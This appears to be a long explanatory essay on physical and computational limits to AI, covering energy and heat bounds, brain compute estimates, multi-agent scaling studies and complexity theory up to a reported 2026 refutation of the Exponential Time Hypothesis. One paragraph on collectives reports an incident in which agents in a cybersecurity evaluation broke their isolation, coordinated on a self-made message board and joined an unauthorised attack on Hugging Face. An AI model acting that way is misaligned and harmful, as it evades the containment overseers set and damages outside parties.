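Lloyd calculated the machine's memory by counting the distinguishable states that a kilogram's worth of energy could take up as radiation in a litre, rather than by using the Bekenstein bound. He got about 2 × 10^31 bits. With all of them in use, each bit could flip about 10^19 times a second. A signal would take about ten billion times longer to cross the machine than a bit takes to flip, so most of its parts would have to work independently.

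Reaching these figures would require converting the computer's entire mass into energy. In an ordinary computer, nearly all the energy is in the form of its particles' mass and does no computing, and billions of electrons may represent a single bit. The ultimate laptop's memory would be a plasma at almost 600 million kelvins, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion, and nobody knows how to contain or program it.

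Error correction would be just as hard, because the laptop can expel information about its errors only by radiating it from its surface. Lloyd calculates that it would overheat unless it made fewer than about one error in ten billion operations. Even at that rate, it would have to take in usable energy and give off heat at 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun's total output. Lloyd concludes that a real machine would have to run well below the maximum speed.

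The limits may also be lower than he thought. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity reduces the maximum by three orders of magnitude for parallel computation and nine for serial computation.

Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter is more useful. A kilogram contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit, and the normal electromagnetic forces between nuclei and electrons did the processing, every bit could change about 10^15 times a second, for a total of 10^40 operations per second. Small quantum computers already store bits on individual atoms, so no law of physics rules this out. Moving the data would still be a serious problem. A machine with only 10^23 bits would take thousands of years to read out its memory at a trillion bits per second.

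### The brain as a benchmark

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. We are uncertain how much computing it does with that power, partly because neurons do not perform floating-point operations (FLOP). Carlsmith therefore asked, in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), how many FLOP per second would be enough for a computer to do every cognitive task the brain can do, given the right software.

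Carlsmith prefers to estimate the brain's computation by counting signals between neurons. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and each neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times per second. That gives 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP to model the effect of each signal, for a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough to match the brain's abilities, and sees a less than 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed.

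Another method, which scales up artificial neural networks that imitate the retina to the whole brain, suggests 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP per second. *Comments on "The Singularity is Nowhere Near"* discusses a blog post by Tim Dettmers that arrives at 10^21 and calls even that an underestimate. Under Landauer's limit, an ideal computer running on 20 watts could erase about 7 × 10^21 bits per second, which Carlsmith translates into about 10^21 FLOP per second with 8-bit numbers. Dettmers's figure would therefore put the brain right at the limit for a machine that erases bits as it goes. This makes a lower figure more plausible, but Carlsmith does not treat it as proof that Dettmers's is too high, because the brain need not work by anything like standard FLOP.

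Dividing Carlsmith's estimates by 20 watts allows a rough comparison with chips:

| System | FLOP per joule |
|---|---|
| Brain, at 10^13 FLOP per second | 5 × 10^11 |
| H100, 16-bit | 1.4 × 10^12 |
| Brain, at 10^15 FLOP per second | 5 × 10^13 |
| Conventional chips at their estimated limit, 16-bit | 2.9 × 10^14 |
| Brain, at 10^17 FLOP per second | 5 × 10^15 |

At Carlsmith's middle estimate, the brain is about 36 times as efficient as an H100. At the low end of his range, the chip would be nearly three times as efficient as the brain, and at the high end, the brain would be thousands of times as efficient as the chip. Conventional chips could overtake the brain before reaching their limit unless the brain's true figure is near the top of that range.

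Efficiency matters less than it seems, because machines aren't limited to the brain's 20 watts. A data centre that supplied one gigawatt to chips as efficient as the H100 would perform 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP per second, enough to match 1.4 million brains at the middle estimate. With chips at the conventional limit, the same power would be enough to match about 290 million. These figures don't imply that anyone has the software to use that much computation, but they make it hard to argue that energy requirements limit machine intelligence to anywhere near the human level.

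### Forethought's estimate of the room for growth

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) tries to say how much room is left altogether. The research organisation calls it a rough note and expresses limited confidence in its methods. It sets aside regulation and other human constraints, and counts how many orders of magnitude effective compute could still grow:

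| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about 12 | AI can learn far more efficiently than a human does |
| Chip technology | about 6 | Chips approach Landauer's limit |
| Chip production on Earth | about 5 | Solar power expands 3,000-fold |
| Chip production in space | about 9 more | Solar collectors capture all the Sun's output |

**Software.** Forethought starts from an estimate that a human's lifetime learning takes 10^24 FLOP, which a brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second would perform in about 30 years. It compares this with 10^29 FLOP for training GPT-6, which did not exist when the note appeared in March 2025. Forethought reached that figure by assuming that training computation would grow by the same factor from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it had from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If each of those operations is as useful as one in the brain, GPT-6 learns 100,000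 times less efficiently than a person, which accounts for the first five orders of magnitude.

The remainder comes from the idea that people are far from ideal learners. They spend little of their lives in focused study, much of the information they take in is poor, and their brains evolved under biological constraints. Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated that improving on all three could add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude. This brings the total to 9 to 15, and Forethought uses the midpoint.

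Both parts are weak. Carlsmith's range for the brain alone would change the first part from five orders of magnitude to anything between three and seven. The assumed training run matters just as much, because a run of 10^27 FLOP would cut the gap to three. A less efficient starting point makes the room for improvement look larger without raising the limit. The second part is based on opinion. In a discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, an author of the underlying paper explained that they had interviewed people about possible gains, asked for their guesses and had others review the results. He called the estimates of the limits "especially speculative" and accepted that a much wider range would be fair. Unlike the figures for chips and energy, the figure of 12 is not derived from a law of physics.

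**Chip technology.** Ho and colleagues expect a 200-fold gain from conventional chips, which accounts for the first two orders of magnitude. For the rest, Forethought assumes that an operation on two 8-bit numbers has to erase about ten bits, since 16 bits go in, 8 come out, and a few more are lost in between. Landauer's limit then allows about 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. Forethought puts current chips at about 10^13 FLOP per joule, 6.5 orders of magnitude below that limit.

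Ten erasures per operation is close to the theoretical minimum. Carlsmith's figures suggest that present multiplying circuits use about a hundred times as many, which would remove two of the six orders of magnitude if designers could not improve on them. The extra energy needed for reliable switching could remove another one or two. Reversible computing could raise the limit, but Forethought leaves it out of the total.

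**Chip production.** Forethought estimates that AI chips use 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity, that this share could rise a hundredfold, and that solar power on Earth could increase energy capture about 3,000-fold. Together these would increase energy use by AI chips by a factor of 300,000, or a little over five orders of magnitude, but would require a large share of the sunlight that reaches the ground. Collecting the rest of the Sun's light in space would add another nine orders of magnitude, since only about one part in two billion of it strikes the Earth.

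Better software alone would thus raise effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude, better software and chips by 18, and all three factors by 23 on Earth or 32 with the whole output of the Sun. If effective compute kept growing tenfold each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate it does now, it would reach the limit on Earth in 23 years. Such steady growth is very unlikely, because replacing a chip technology or covering deserts with solar panels takes much longer than improving a program.

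All these figures measure effective compute, not intelligence. Genewein and colleagues think that exponential growth in effective compute could produce anything from linear to exponential growth in capabilities. The software estimate is even further from a measure of intelligence, because it describes how much less computation a machine might need to learn what a person learns. A machine that needed only a trillionth of the computation could use the rest to learn more, think longer or run more copies of itself, but on some hard problems a trillion times more computation helps very little.

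## Delay and coordination in very large minds

Effective compute is the total number of operations performed, wherever they take place. A single mind also has to combine the results of those operations, and no signal travels faster than light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. A larger computer has room for more processors, but messages take longer to cross it. The faster the processors run, the more operations each one could perform in the time it spends waiting for a message.

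### The trade-off between speed and size

If a signal must pass between two parts of a mind within one millisecond, then even at light speed the parts can be at most 300 km apart, or 150 km if the sender also needs a reply in that time. If the same mind runs a million times faster, the millisecond becomes a nanosecond and the one-way limit shrinks to 30 cm. Nerve fibres carry signals at up to about 100 metres a second, three million times slower than light, so a nerve signal covers only about 10 cm in a millisecond, roughly the size of a brain.

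*The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (Sandberg, 1999) measures delay as the ratio of the time a signal takes to cross a system to the time one basic processing step takes. For the brain, the ratio is about 1. For a 1990s microprocessor, it was a hundredth or less, so signal travel added little delay.

A person as a whole perceives and acts over hundreds of milliseconds, so not everything in a mind has to happen within a millisecond. Sandberg calculates that a humanlike mind running at normal speed could stretch across 30,000 km before delay slowed it down. Light travels that distance in a tenth of a second.

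| Speed relative to a human | Span for parts that need 1 ms | Span for a whole that needs 100 ms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 km | 30,000 km |
| 1,000 | 300 m | 30 km |
| 1,000,000 | 30 cm | 30 m |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.3 mm | 3 cm |

A mind that thinks at human speed could therefore be wider than the Earth. One that thinks a million times faster would have to fit inside a building, with its most closely linked parts in a single cabinet.

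### Planet-sized computers

Heat also limits size. A sphere's volume grows with the cube of its radius but its surface only with the square, so a bigger computer has less surface to cool each cubic metre. If it cools only by radiating, its radius can be at most 3σT⁴/P. Here T is the highest temperature it can stand, P is the heat each cubic metre gives off, and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W m⁻² K⁻⁴. Sandberg's later blog post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, puts the heat output of brain tissue at about 14,300 watts per cubic metre. A sphere with that output could have a radius of up to 2 km at 3,600 kelvins, where molecular matter melts, but only 12 metres at a more realistic 1,000 kelvins.

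Pumping coolant through the interior allows a larger machine, but the pipes take up space and push the processors further apart. Slowing the processors allows a much larger one. In one design the post considers, running every processor at about 3% of full speed cuts its heat a thousandfold, so the machine's radius can grow a thousandfold, from 470 metres to 470 km. The larger machine does about 30 million times as much computing in total.

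The larger machine is also less of a single mind. Its processors run at 3% of the speed, so they can be about 30 times as far apart and still stay synchronized. But the machine is 1,000 times as wide, so it contains about 30,000 times as many regions that are each synchronized internally.

Wiring also becomes a problem as a computer grows. Sandberg's 1999 paper sketches a computer called Zeus, a diamond-like sphere with a radius of 9,000 km. Each processing node has 100 links, one of which runs to a distant part of the sphere. Doubling the radius makes room for eight times as many nodes, but the long links also double in length, so they take up 16 times the volume. In Zeus the links fill about 2,200 times as much space as the nodes, which form a layer 1,350 metres thick around an interior full of cables. A signal takes 0.03 seconds to travel the radius, long enough for each node to take 30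 billion steps.

There is no exact size at which one mind becomes many. A planet-sized mind with a radius of 6,000 km could synchronize all its parts about 25 times a second, fast enough for the whole to react at something like human speed. In people, fast low-level systems handle most perception and movement, slower systems step in when needed, and the person still feels like one mind. Sandberg conjectures that with more such layers, larger minds could stay unified despite longer delays.

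That may be right, but the human example covers only delays of a fraction of a second. In Sandberg's swarm of computers around the Sun, a message between distant parts takes 11 minutes on average. A processor that takes one step per picosecond could complete 660 trillion steps in that time. The parts would reach most of their conclusions without exchanging messages, so the swarm would be more like a society than a mind.

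### Delay in training runs

AI developers already face a small version of this problem. During training, thousands of chips work on different parts of the data or the model and must combine their results for each update before starting the next. A 90-day run lasts 7.8 million seconds, so if it needs a million updates, each must take no more than 7.8 seconds on average. Extra chips shorten the arithmetic in each update but not the time signals take to travel between chips.

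In *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024), Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated that in a three-month training run, many chips would start to sit idle waiting for data above about 10^28 FLOP, and that a run above about 10^31 FLOP would be infeasible. The lower figure was about a hundred times the largest run of the time. Genewein and colleagues report that training computation has grown about fourfold a year, and at that rate a hundredfold increase takes a little over three years. Both limits depend on how models are built and trained, and could be raised by processing more data in each update or using fewer, wider layers.

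Since then, developers have put more computation into running trained models, either by letting one model work on a problem for longer or by running many copies at once. Copies that exchange only text need far less bandwidth than chips training one model together, and they can run in data centres that are far apart. For this kind of computation, the main uncertainty is how much copies gain from working together.

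### What limits a speed superintelligence

A mind that runs faster produces more heat and has to fit into less space. A machine that did the brain's work on the brain's 20 watts would need 20 megawatts to run a million times faster at the same energy per operation. If it had to fit into a sphere 30 cm across, it would give off about 1,400 watts per cubic centimetre, compared with the figure of about 100 that Sandberg uses in his blog post for an ordinary processor.

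Power rises in proportion to speed and the permitted volume falls with the cube of speed, so the heat per cubic centimetre rises with the fourth power of the speed-up. At 100,000 times human speed, the sphere could be three metres across and would give off only 0.14 watts per cubic centimetre. On these rough assumptions, heat becomes a serious problem at a speed-up of several hundred thousand. Hardware ten times as efficient would raise that figure by a factor of less than two. The limit is still high, since a mind at 100,000 times human speed would do a year's thinking in about five minutes.

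Steps that must happen in order can reduce the benefit well before then, as Amdahl's law implies. *Streaming Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) gives a simple case, a chain of A AI agents that each take S reasoning steps. If each agent waits for the previous one to finish, the chain takes A × S steps. If each starts as soon as the previous one has produced its first step, the chain takes S + A − 1 steps, which makes it faster by a factor of

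AS / (S + A − 1).

With 16 agents and 16 steps each, the factor is 8.3. The factor never exceeds S, the number of steps each agent must take in order, however long the chain becomes. Measured speeds on competition mathematics problems followed the formula.

The outside world does not speed up either. To a mind running 100,000 times faster than a person, a one-second wait for a reply would be like 28 hours.

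Speed is also of little use to a mind that gains little from extra thinking time, as is often the case with current AI agents. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) made five models keep working after they tried to stop. Most improved at first and then levelled off or got worse, partly because the growing record of earlier work interfered with answers they had already got right.

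*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compared working longer on one attempt with making several independent attempts and keeping the best. If one side makes ten attempts and the other makes one, all equally good on average, the odds are 10 to 1 that the best of the eleven comes from the first side. Repeated sampling therefore gains 400 Elo points for each tenfold increase in computation. Across four benchmarks, agents that kept working eventually did no better than repeated sampling. These are limits of present designs, and people also get stuck on a problem after a few hours. But if a mind gets stuck, speeding it up a thousandfold would mostly make it get stuck sooner.

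### What limits a collective

Adding members to a group avoids the need to make any one of them faster, but the members have to communicate. Ten agents that all talk to one another form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. Agents may also duplicate each other's work. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have blamed redundant output, low diversity and coordination overhead for the disappointing results of larger groups.

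Correlated errors are harder to remove, because more communication can make them worse. Suppose five agents are each right 70% of the time and vote on an answer. The majority is right 84% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 70% of the time if they all make the same mistakes, no matter how many agents vote.

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT report a large controlled experiment on coordination overhead. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team: agents working independently, agents debating as equals, agents directed by a coordinator, and agents with both a coordinator and direct contact with each other. The study covered nine models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 260 combinations of model, team and task. Teams and single agents had the same total budget of steps.

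| Task | Best team against a single agent | Worst team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

Financial analysis suited teams because members could search different kinds of sources at the same time. In Minecraft, a single agent made a wall in three steps: it looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe to one agent and had another check an inventory that everyone could already see, and their messages used up steps needed for the job. Coordination added 58% to 515% overhead compared with a single agent, depending on the type of team.

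Teams tended to do worse than a single agent when the single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. This is a loose tendency, since the statistical model behind it explains only a little over a third of the variation in results, and two of the six benchmarks used only 20 tasks each. The study also reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, but this figure estimates the extra work that coordination failures cause. Measured by failed tasks, the factor was only about 1.1 to 1.3.

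### Larger groups of agents

Kim and colleagues held the budget fixed, so their results show how to divide a given amount of computation. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) increased the budget to 100 agents working for 12 hours. They used 12 tasks, such as speeding up code for graphics chips and writing formal proofs, in which a program can score every attempt and only the best one counts.

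Ten separate teams of ten agents beat 100 independent agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and their scores were 27% higher on average across all 12. On the hardest proof task, the teams scored 54.8 out of 100 and the independent agents scored 19.0. The ten teams also beat a single team of 100 by 8% to 30% on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tested one. The single team's score fell on all four when it grew from 64 agents to 100.

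Wang and colleagues explain the result with a simple model. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of a large number N of independent attempts averages about

μ + σ√(2 ln N).

Teamwork raises μ, and extra attempts raise the second term, but only slowly. The best of ten attempts is about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of a hundred 2.5, and the best of a thousand 3.2. One large team makes only one attempt, so it does not benefit from the second term. The model correctly predicted whether small teams would beat independent agents on 9 of the 12 tasks.

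The small teams did worse when one agent was appointed to assign the work. But Kim and colleagues found that a coordinator gave the best results in financial analysis, so no form of organisation seems to suit every task.

Much larger groups can still do better on some tasks. *Agensh* (2026) had agents recreate pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats, within six hours. One agent's version passed 34% of the tests, 128 agents reached 51%, and 1,024 reached 55%. Pandoc handles many formats, so the work is probably easier to divide than a proof. Even so, each doubling of the number of agents added about 2.4 percentage points on average up to 128 agents, and about 1.4 after that.

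Fitted curves can make a ceiling look better established than it is. *AIRA_2* (2026) fits the performance of AI research agents to a formula in which the score approaches 100 as the number of agents grows. The levelling off is an assumption built into the formula before fitting, not a finding.

### An organisation whose output per member keeps rising

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, ask under what condition an organisation made up entirely of AIs would never become too large. Their economic model separates competence, which is how well members do their tasks, from coordination, which is how well they work together. In the paper's main example, output per member in an organisation of size m is

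L × e^(φm/(1+m)) × (1 + m)^(y − 1).

The first factor, L, is competence. The second is the benefit of dividing up the work, which rises quickly and then levels off, with φ set at 1.75. The third depends on coordination, y. If y is below 1, this factor shrinks as the organisation grows and eventually outweighs the benefit of dividing up the work. Output per member then peaks at a size of φ/(1 − y) − 1, which is 6 members when y is 0.75, about 16 when it is 0.9, and 174 when it is 0.99. Greater competence raises output at every size but doesn't change the best size.

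If y is above 1, the third factor grows with size, and output per member rises without bound, though the rise can be slow. With y at 1.1, an organisation has to become about a million times larger to quadruple its output per member.

The general model assumes that the output of a very large organisation is proportional to m^γ, where m is the number of members and γ depends on who they are, not on how many there are. Output per member is then proportional to m^(γ − 1), which has no upper bound if γ is above 1. This result depends on γ staying fixed as the organisation grows, so that an organisation of a trillion gains the same percentage from each doubling as an organisation of a million. If γ fell below 1 at some very large size, output per member would peak there and decline. Sandberg's calculations give a reason to expect this, because in a very large system the links grow faster than the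 processors, and delay and heat also increase.

Imas and colleagues say that whether AI will cross the threshold is an empirical question and that their results are not forecasts, but they give reasons why it might. Copies of one model share the same internal representations, can hand over their complete working state without summarising it, and can pursue the same objective, whereas people forget, misunderstand one another and also pursue their own career interests.

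Identical copies also have a disadvantage because they share the same weaknesses. In the example, a coder with skills of 9 in coding and 1 in writing has a competence of only 1.8, because the weaker skill limits the whole product. A writer with the opposite skills also has a competence of 1.8. Together they average 5 in both skills and have a competence of 5, but any number of copies of the coder would still have a competence of 1.8.

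Current systems appear to be below the threshold. Imas and colleagues cite failure rates of 41% to 87% for groups of AI agents on benchmark tasks. They also report that Noam Brown of OpenAI credits coordination between agents with less than 10% of recent frontier breakthroughs. In the pandoc experiment, 1,024 agents passed only 1.6 times as many tests as one agent. But this is a weak test of the model, which predicts runaway growth only where demand is practically unlimited, because a single program has a limited number of tests to pass.

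An incident in July 2026 shows that large groups of agents can coordinate without being good at their task. About 1,200 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation were supposed to be isolated, but they set up a message board and exchanged 70,000 messages. According to Imas and colleagues, the messages centred on shared false beliefs about how the evaluation graded them. About 700 of the agents joined an unauthorised attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

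### Why quality has no agreed limit

Delay, heat and communication overhead limit how fast a mind can run and how many members it can have. We can infer much less from them about how well it can think with the resources it has. Finding a name in an alphabetical list of a billion by reading from the top takes 500 million steps on average. Repeatedly checking the middle entry and discarding the half that can't contain the name takes about 30. Switching to the second method shortens the search more than running the first ten million times faster would, and it needs no extra hardware. Nobody has a general way to calculate how many such improvements remain.

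Quality also lacks an agreed unit. The Legg-Hutter score has a maximum, but nobody can compute how far below it people are.

Research on human experts gives some idea of what higher quality might involve. Sotala describes a fire lieutenant who ordered his crew out of a house because a kitchen fire was hotter and quieter than it should have been. The floor collapsed just after they left, because the real fire was in the basement. The lieutenant noticed the difference because experience had taught him what a normal kitchen fire is like, not because he thought faster than a novice. Sotala therefore treats quality as the ability to learn from few observations which actions will succeed.

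On that view, the limit may come from the subject being studied as much as from the mind studying it. Sotala cites Shanteau's (1992) comparison of professions, in which weather forecasters and chess masters perform well while stockbrokers and clinical psychologists perform badly. Shanteau attributed much of the difference to feedback. Forecasters face the same kind of task every day and soon learn whether they were right. A better mind might learn more from poor feedback, but it would still be limited by the information the feedback contains.

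The three forms can partly substitute for one another, which makes a separate ceiling on quality even harder to identify. Wang and colleagues compared teams of agents running a small model with agents running a much stronger one, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the hardest proof task, one agent of the stronger model beat a team of ten of the weaker. But eight teams of the weaker model scored 52.0, while five agents of the stronger model scored 47.9 for the same price. At equal cost, the teams won on four of eight tasks. A program could check every answer in these tasks, so the teams only had to produce one good attempt among many. Without such a check, someone needs quality to recognise the good attempt.

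## Problems that need too many steps to solve

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. Adding up the length of a proposed delivery route is easy, but finding the shortest route past a few hundred addresses takes far more work. Complexity theory studies how the number of steps a problem requires grows with the problem's size. For some problems, the number seems to grow so fast that no realistic amount of computation could solve large cases.

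### 3-SAT, P and NP

The standard example is a puzzle called 3-SAT. It has n variables, each true or false, and a list of clauses, each joining three variables or their negations with "or". The clause (x₁ or not x₂ or x₃), for instance, fails only if x₁ is false, x₂ is true and x₃ is false. Solving the puzzle means determining whether any assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. There are 2^n assignments, so trying them all takes about 2^n steps.

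P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. This means the number of steps, even in the worst case, grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. NP is the class of problems for which every yes answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. For 3-SAT, the proof is an assignment that satisfies every clause. Every problem in P is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, but nobody has proved it.

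3-SAT is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would provide one for every problem in NP. Small changes to a problem can greatly change its difficulty. The University of Maryland's *Good but still Exp Algorithms for 3SAT* notes that the problem is in P if each clause contains only two variables. Yet counting the assignments that satisfy such a formula still appears to be hard.

### How little extra computation buys

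If a method takes 2^n steps for n variables, each additional variable doubles the work, so ten times more computation lets it handle only about 3.3 (log₂ 10) more variables. Forethought thinks effective compute could still grow by 32 orders of magnitude using the whole output of the Sun, which would allow about 106 more variables.

Some methods take fewer steps than trying every assignment. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, gives 2^(0.4092n) steps for n variables as the best earlier guarantee for a 3-SAT algorithm that makes no random choices. At that rate, each tenfold increase in computation still adds only a fixed number of variables, though more than it would when trying every assignment.

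| Steps needed | With 10 times the computation | With 10^32 times the computation |
|---|---|---|
| 2^n | 3.3 more variables | 106 more variables |
| 2^(0.4092n) | 8.1 more variables | 260 more variables |
| n³ | 2.2 times as many variables | 46 billion times as many variables |

The same arithmetic applies to the gap between people and machines. A person who tried one assignment per second would need 12 days to try every assignment of 20 variables. A chip that tried 10^15 per second could get through about 70 variables in the same time, only 50 more.

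### Walsh's argument and Gwern's reply

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, used this kind of growth as an argument against runaway machine intelligence in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). He pointed out that even exponential growth in computing power is too slow for algorithms whose running time grows faster. For example, if computers doubled in speed every two years, a program that tried every true-or-false assignment could handle only one more variable every two years in the same running time. Walsh added that faster computers would not help with undecidable problems, which no algorithm can solve.

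This is a good argument that some tasks have a practical ceiling, but a much weaker one that the ceiling is near the human level, because people face the same steep growth with far less computation. The writer Gwern Branwen made this and other objections in *Complexity no bar to AI* (2014). He argued that hard problems can often be solved with less computation than their complexity class suggests, that AIs could use far more resources than people, and that a small advantage on each task can have large consequences, especially if it compounds or if many copies of the AI have it. He thought any one of these points was enough to defeat the argument.

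Small advantages are easy to underrate. Two companies competing for the same contract may both face NP-complete scheduling problems. If one can plan for 70 jobs and the other for 60, the first may win every time, even though the difficulty grows exponentially with the number of jobs for both.

### Worst cases and typical cases

Statements about P and NP concern the worst case, the hardest instance of a problem at each size. In 2003 and 2004, researchers found the shortest round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden, a problem that seems hopeless judging only by the number of possible tours, which has about 99,000 digits.

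According to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026), Keld Helsgaun found a tour 855,597 units long on 18 March 2003. By June, researchers had proved that no tour could be shorter than 855,528 units, so his could be shortened by at most 69 units, less than 0.01%. On 20 May 2004, the proven minimum reached 855,597, so Helsgaun's tour was optimal. The whole computation took the equivalent of about 85 years on one processor.

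Nobody could have checked all the tours one by one. Researchers usually prove that a tour is the shortest by relaxing the rules, for example by letting a tour use half of one road and half of another. The shortest relaxed tour is easy to find and can't be longer than the shortest real one, so its length is a lower bound. They then add rules that exclude impossible combinations, which raises the bound. When new rules stop helping, they split the problem into cases. Each step can rule out an enormous number of tours at once.

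Programs for 3-SAT have had similar success. According to lecture notes from MIT CSAIL, they often solve practical instances very efficiently, though some still take exponential time. In 1992 Mitchell, Selman and Levesque generated random formulas and found that the hardest had about 4.3 clauses per variable, where roughly half of the formulas had a solution. Formulas with fewer clauses per variable were easier because many assignments satisfied them, and formulas with more were easier because contradictions appeared quickly.

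These examples show that NP-complete problems can sometimes be solved, but they do not show that typical cases are always easy. Encryption depends on problems that seem to be hard for almost every randomly chosen key. People choose those instances for their difficulty, so a superintelligence might be no more able to solve them directly than anyone else.

### Approximate answers and easier problems

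In June 2003 the Swedish tour was already good enough for any driver. Another eleven months of work only proved that it was the shortest. Theory also supports accepting a nearly shortest tour when the map is flat, because for any fixed margin of error, such as 1%, a polynomial-time algorithm is guaranteed to find a tour within that margin of the shortest.

Some problems are hard even to approximate. One example is satisfying as many clauses as possible in a 3-SAT formula where each clause has three different variables. A random assignment has a 1/8 chance of getting all three variables in a clause wrong, so on average it satisfies 7/8 of the clauses. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that guaranteeing any fixed improvement on 7/8 is NP-hard, even for formulas that some assignment satisfies completely. If P and NP differ, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee such an improvement over random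 assignment.

This result is the best reply to the claim that approximations make complexity irrelevant, but it applies only to worst cases. Practical programs often do much better than 7/8, because the formulas people care about are seldom the ones the proof constructs.

Quantum computers don't remove the difficulty either. Grover's algorithm searches N possibilities in about √N steps, so it would need about 2^(n/2) steps to search all 2^n assignments of n true-or-false variables. It could therefore handle twice as many variables in the same number of steps. Bennett and colleagues proved in the 1990s that no quantum algorithm can do better if it only tests candidates and doesn't use the problem's structure. Quantum computers have a much larger advantage on a few problems, such as factoring large numbers, but nobody has found a comparable advantage on an NP-complete problem.

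An agent can also switch to an easier problem that serves the same goal. Predicting how an arbitrary protein folds may be very hard, but a drug designer needs only one protein that does the job and folds predictably. A spy who can't break a code may be able to steal the key. This works when there are several ways to reach the goal, which is common in engineering but rarer in mathematics, where a question usually has to be answered as it stands. It also fails if an opponent has blocked the easier ways.

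Computational complexity therefore limits particular tasks. How much this reduces a system's power in the world depends on how often the system cannot avoid those tasks, which nobody has measured.

### The claim that learning human-like AI is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues argued that building human-like AI, at least by training it on data, would take too many computational steps to be feasible. If they are right, the upper limit for machine learning is below the human level.

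Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer with a perfect learning method and unlimited access to examples of human behaviour, each of which pairs a situation with what a person might do in it. The method has to find a program, no longer than a given length, that chooses suitable behaviour at least slightly more often than random guessing would. They show that an efficient method of this kind could also solve a problem already known to be hard, which is to decide whether some short program predicts a given source of data perfectly or no short program does better than chance. They conclude that no such efficient method exists unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP efficiently.

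Michael Guerzhoy replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the data. It requires the method to work for any distribution of situations and behaviours, including ones constructed to be impossible to learn, but human behaviour is far from arbitrary. To repair the proof, someone would have to define "human-like" precisely, show that such behaviour is hard to learn, and account for the built-in biases of real learning systems, which find some patterns much more easily than others.

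Guerzhoy's objection is convincing. The proof doesn't depend on the behaviour being human, so the same reasoning would suggest that no efficient method can learn to recognise cats, which machines do very well. The theorem shows that no learner can be efficient on everything, but it doesn't show which skills are learnable.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

If P and NP differ, no polynomial-time algorithm solves 3-SAT, but one could still be much faster than 2^n, where n is the number of variables. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the stronger conjecture that, for some constant ε > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(εn) steps. This is called the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). If it is true, better algorithms could lower the multiple of n in the exponent, but not below ε. Hundreds of papers have shown that, if ETH holds, other problems also have no much faster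 algorithms.

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted ETH, and Anthropic announced its own refutation a few hours later. GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports that both models had found their proofs on 16 October. OpenAI then had three researchers spend ten days making its proof more readable before publishing it.

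According to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, both algorithms count the satisfying assignments of a formula in

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

steps, where O hides a constant factor. The exponent eventually drops below any fixed fraction of n, which is what ETH had ruled out, but it does so extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and a constant of 1, the exponent is still 66% of n when there are 2^100 variables, and 13% of n when there are 2^10,000.

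Majdoddin's account of Anthropic's algorithm explains why progress is so slow. In the simpler version, the algorithm sorts the clauses into groups, each of which becomes a node in a network. Nodes that involve the same variable must assign it the same value. The algorithm rewrites these conditions as a sum of positive and negative terms that each take less computation. It then merges nodes and repeats the process on the smaller network. Each additional level divides the exponent by about √2 but roughly squares the number of nodes the network must start with. Ten levels would divide the exponent by about 32 and raise the starting number of nodes to about its 1,024th power.

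### What Lean has checked and what experts have confirmed

Both companies published versions of their proofs in Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, OpenAI's Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker time bound than its paper, but still one strong enough to refute ETH.

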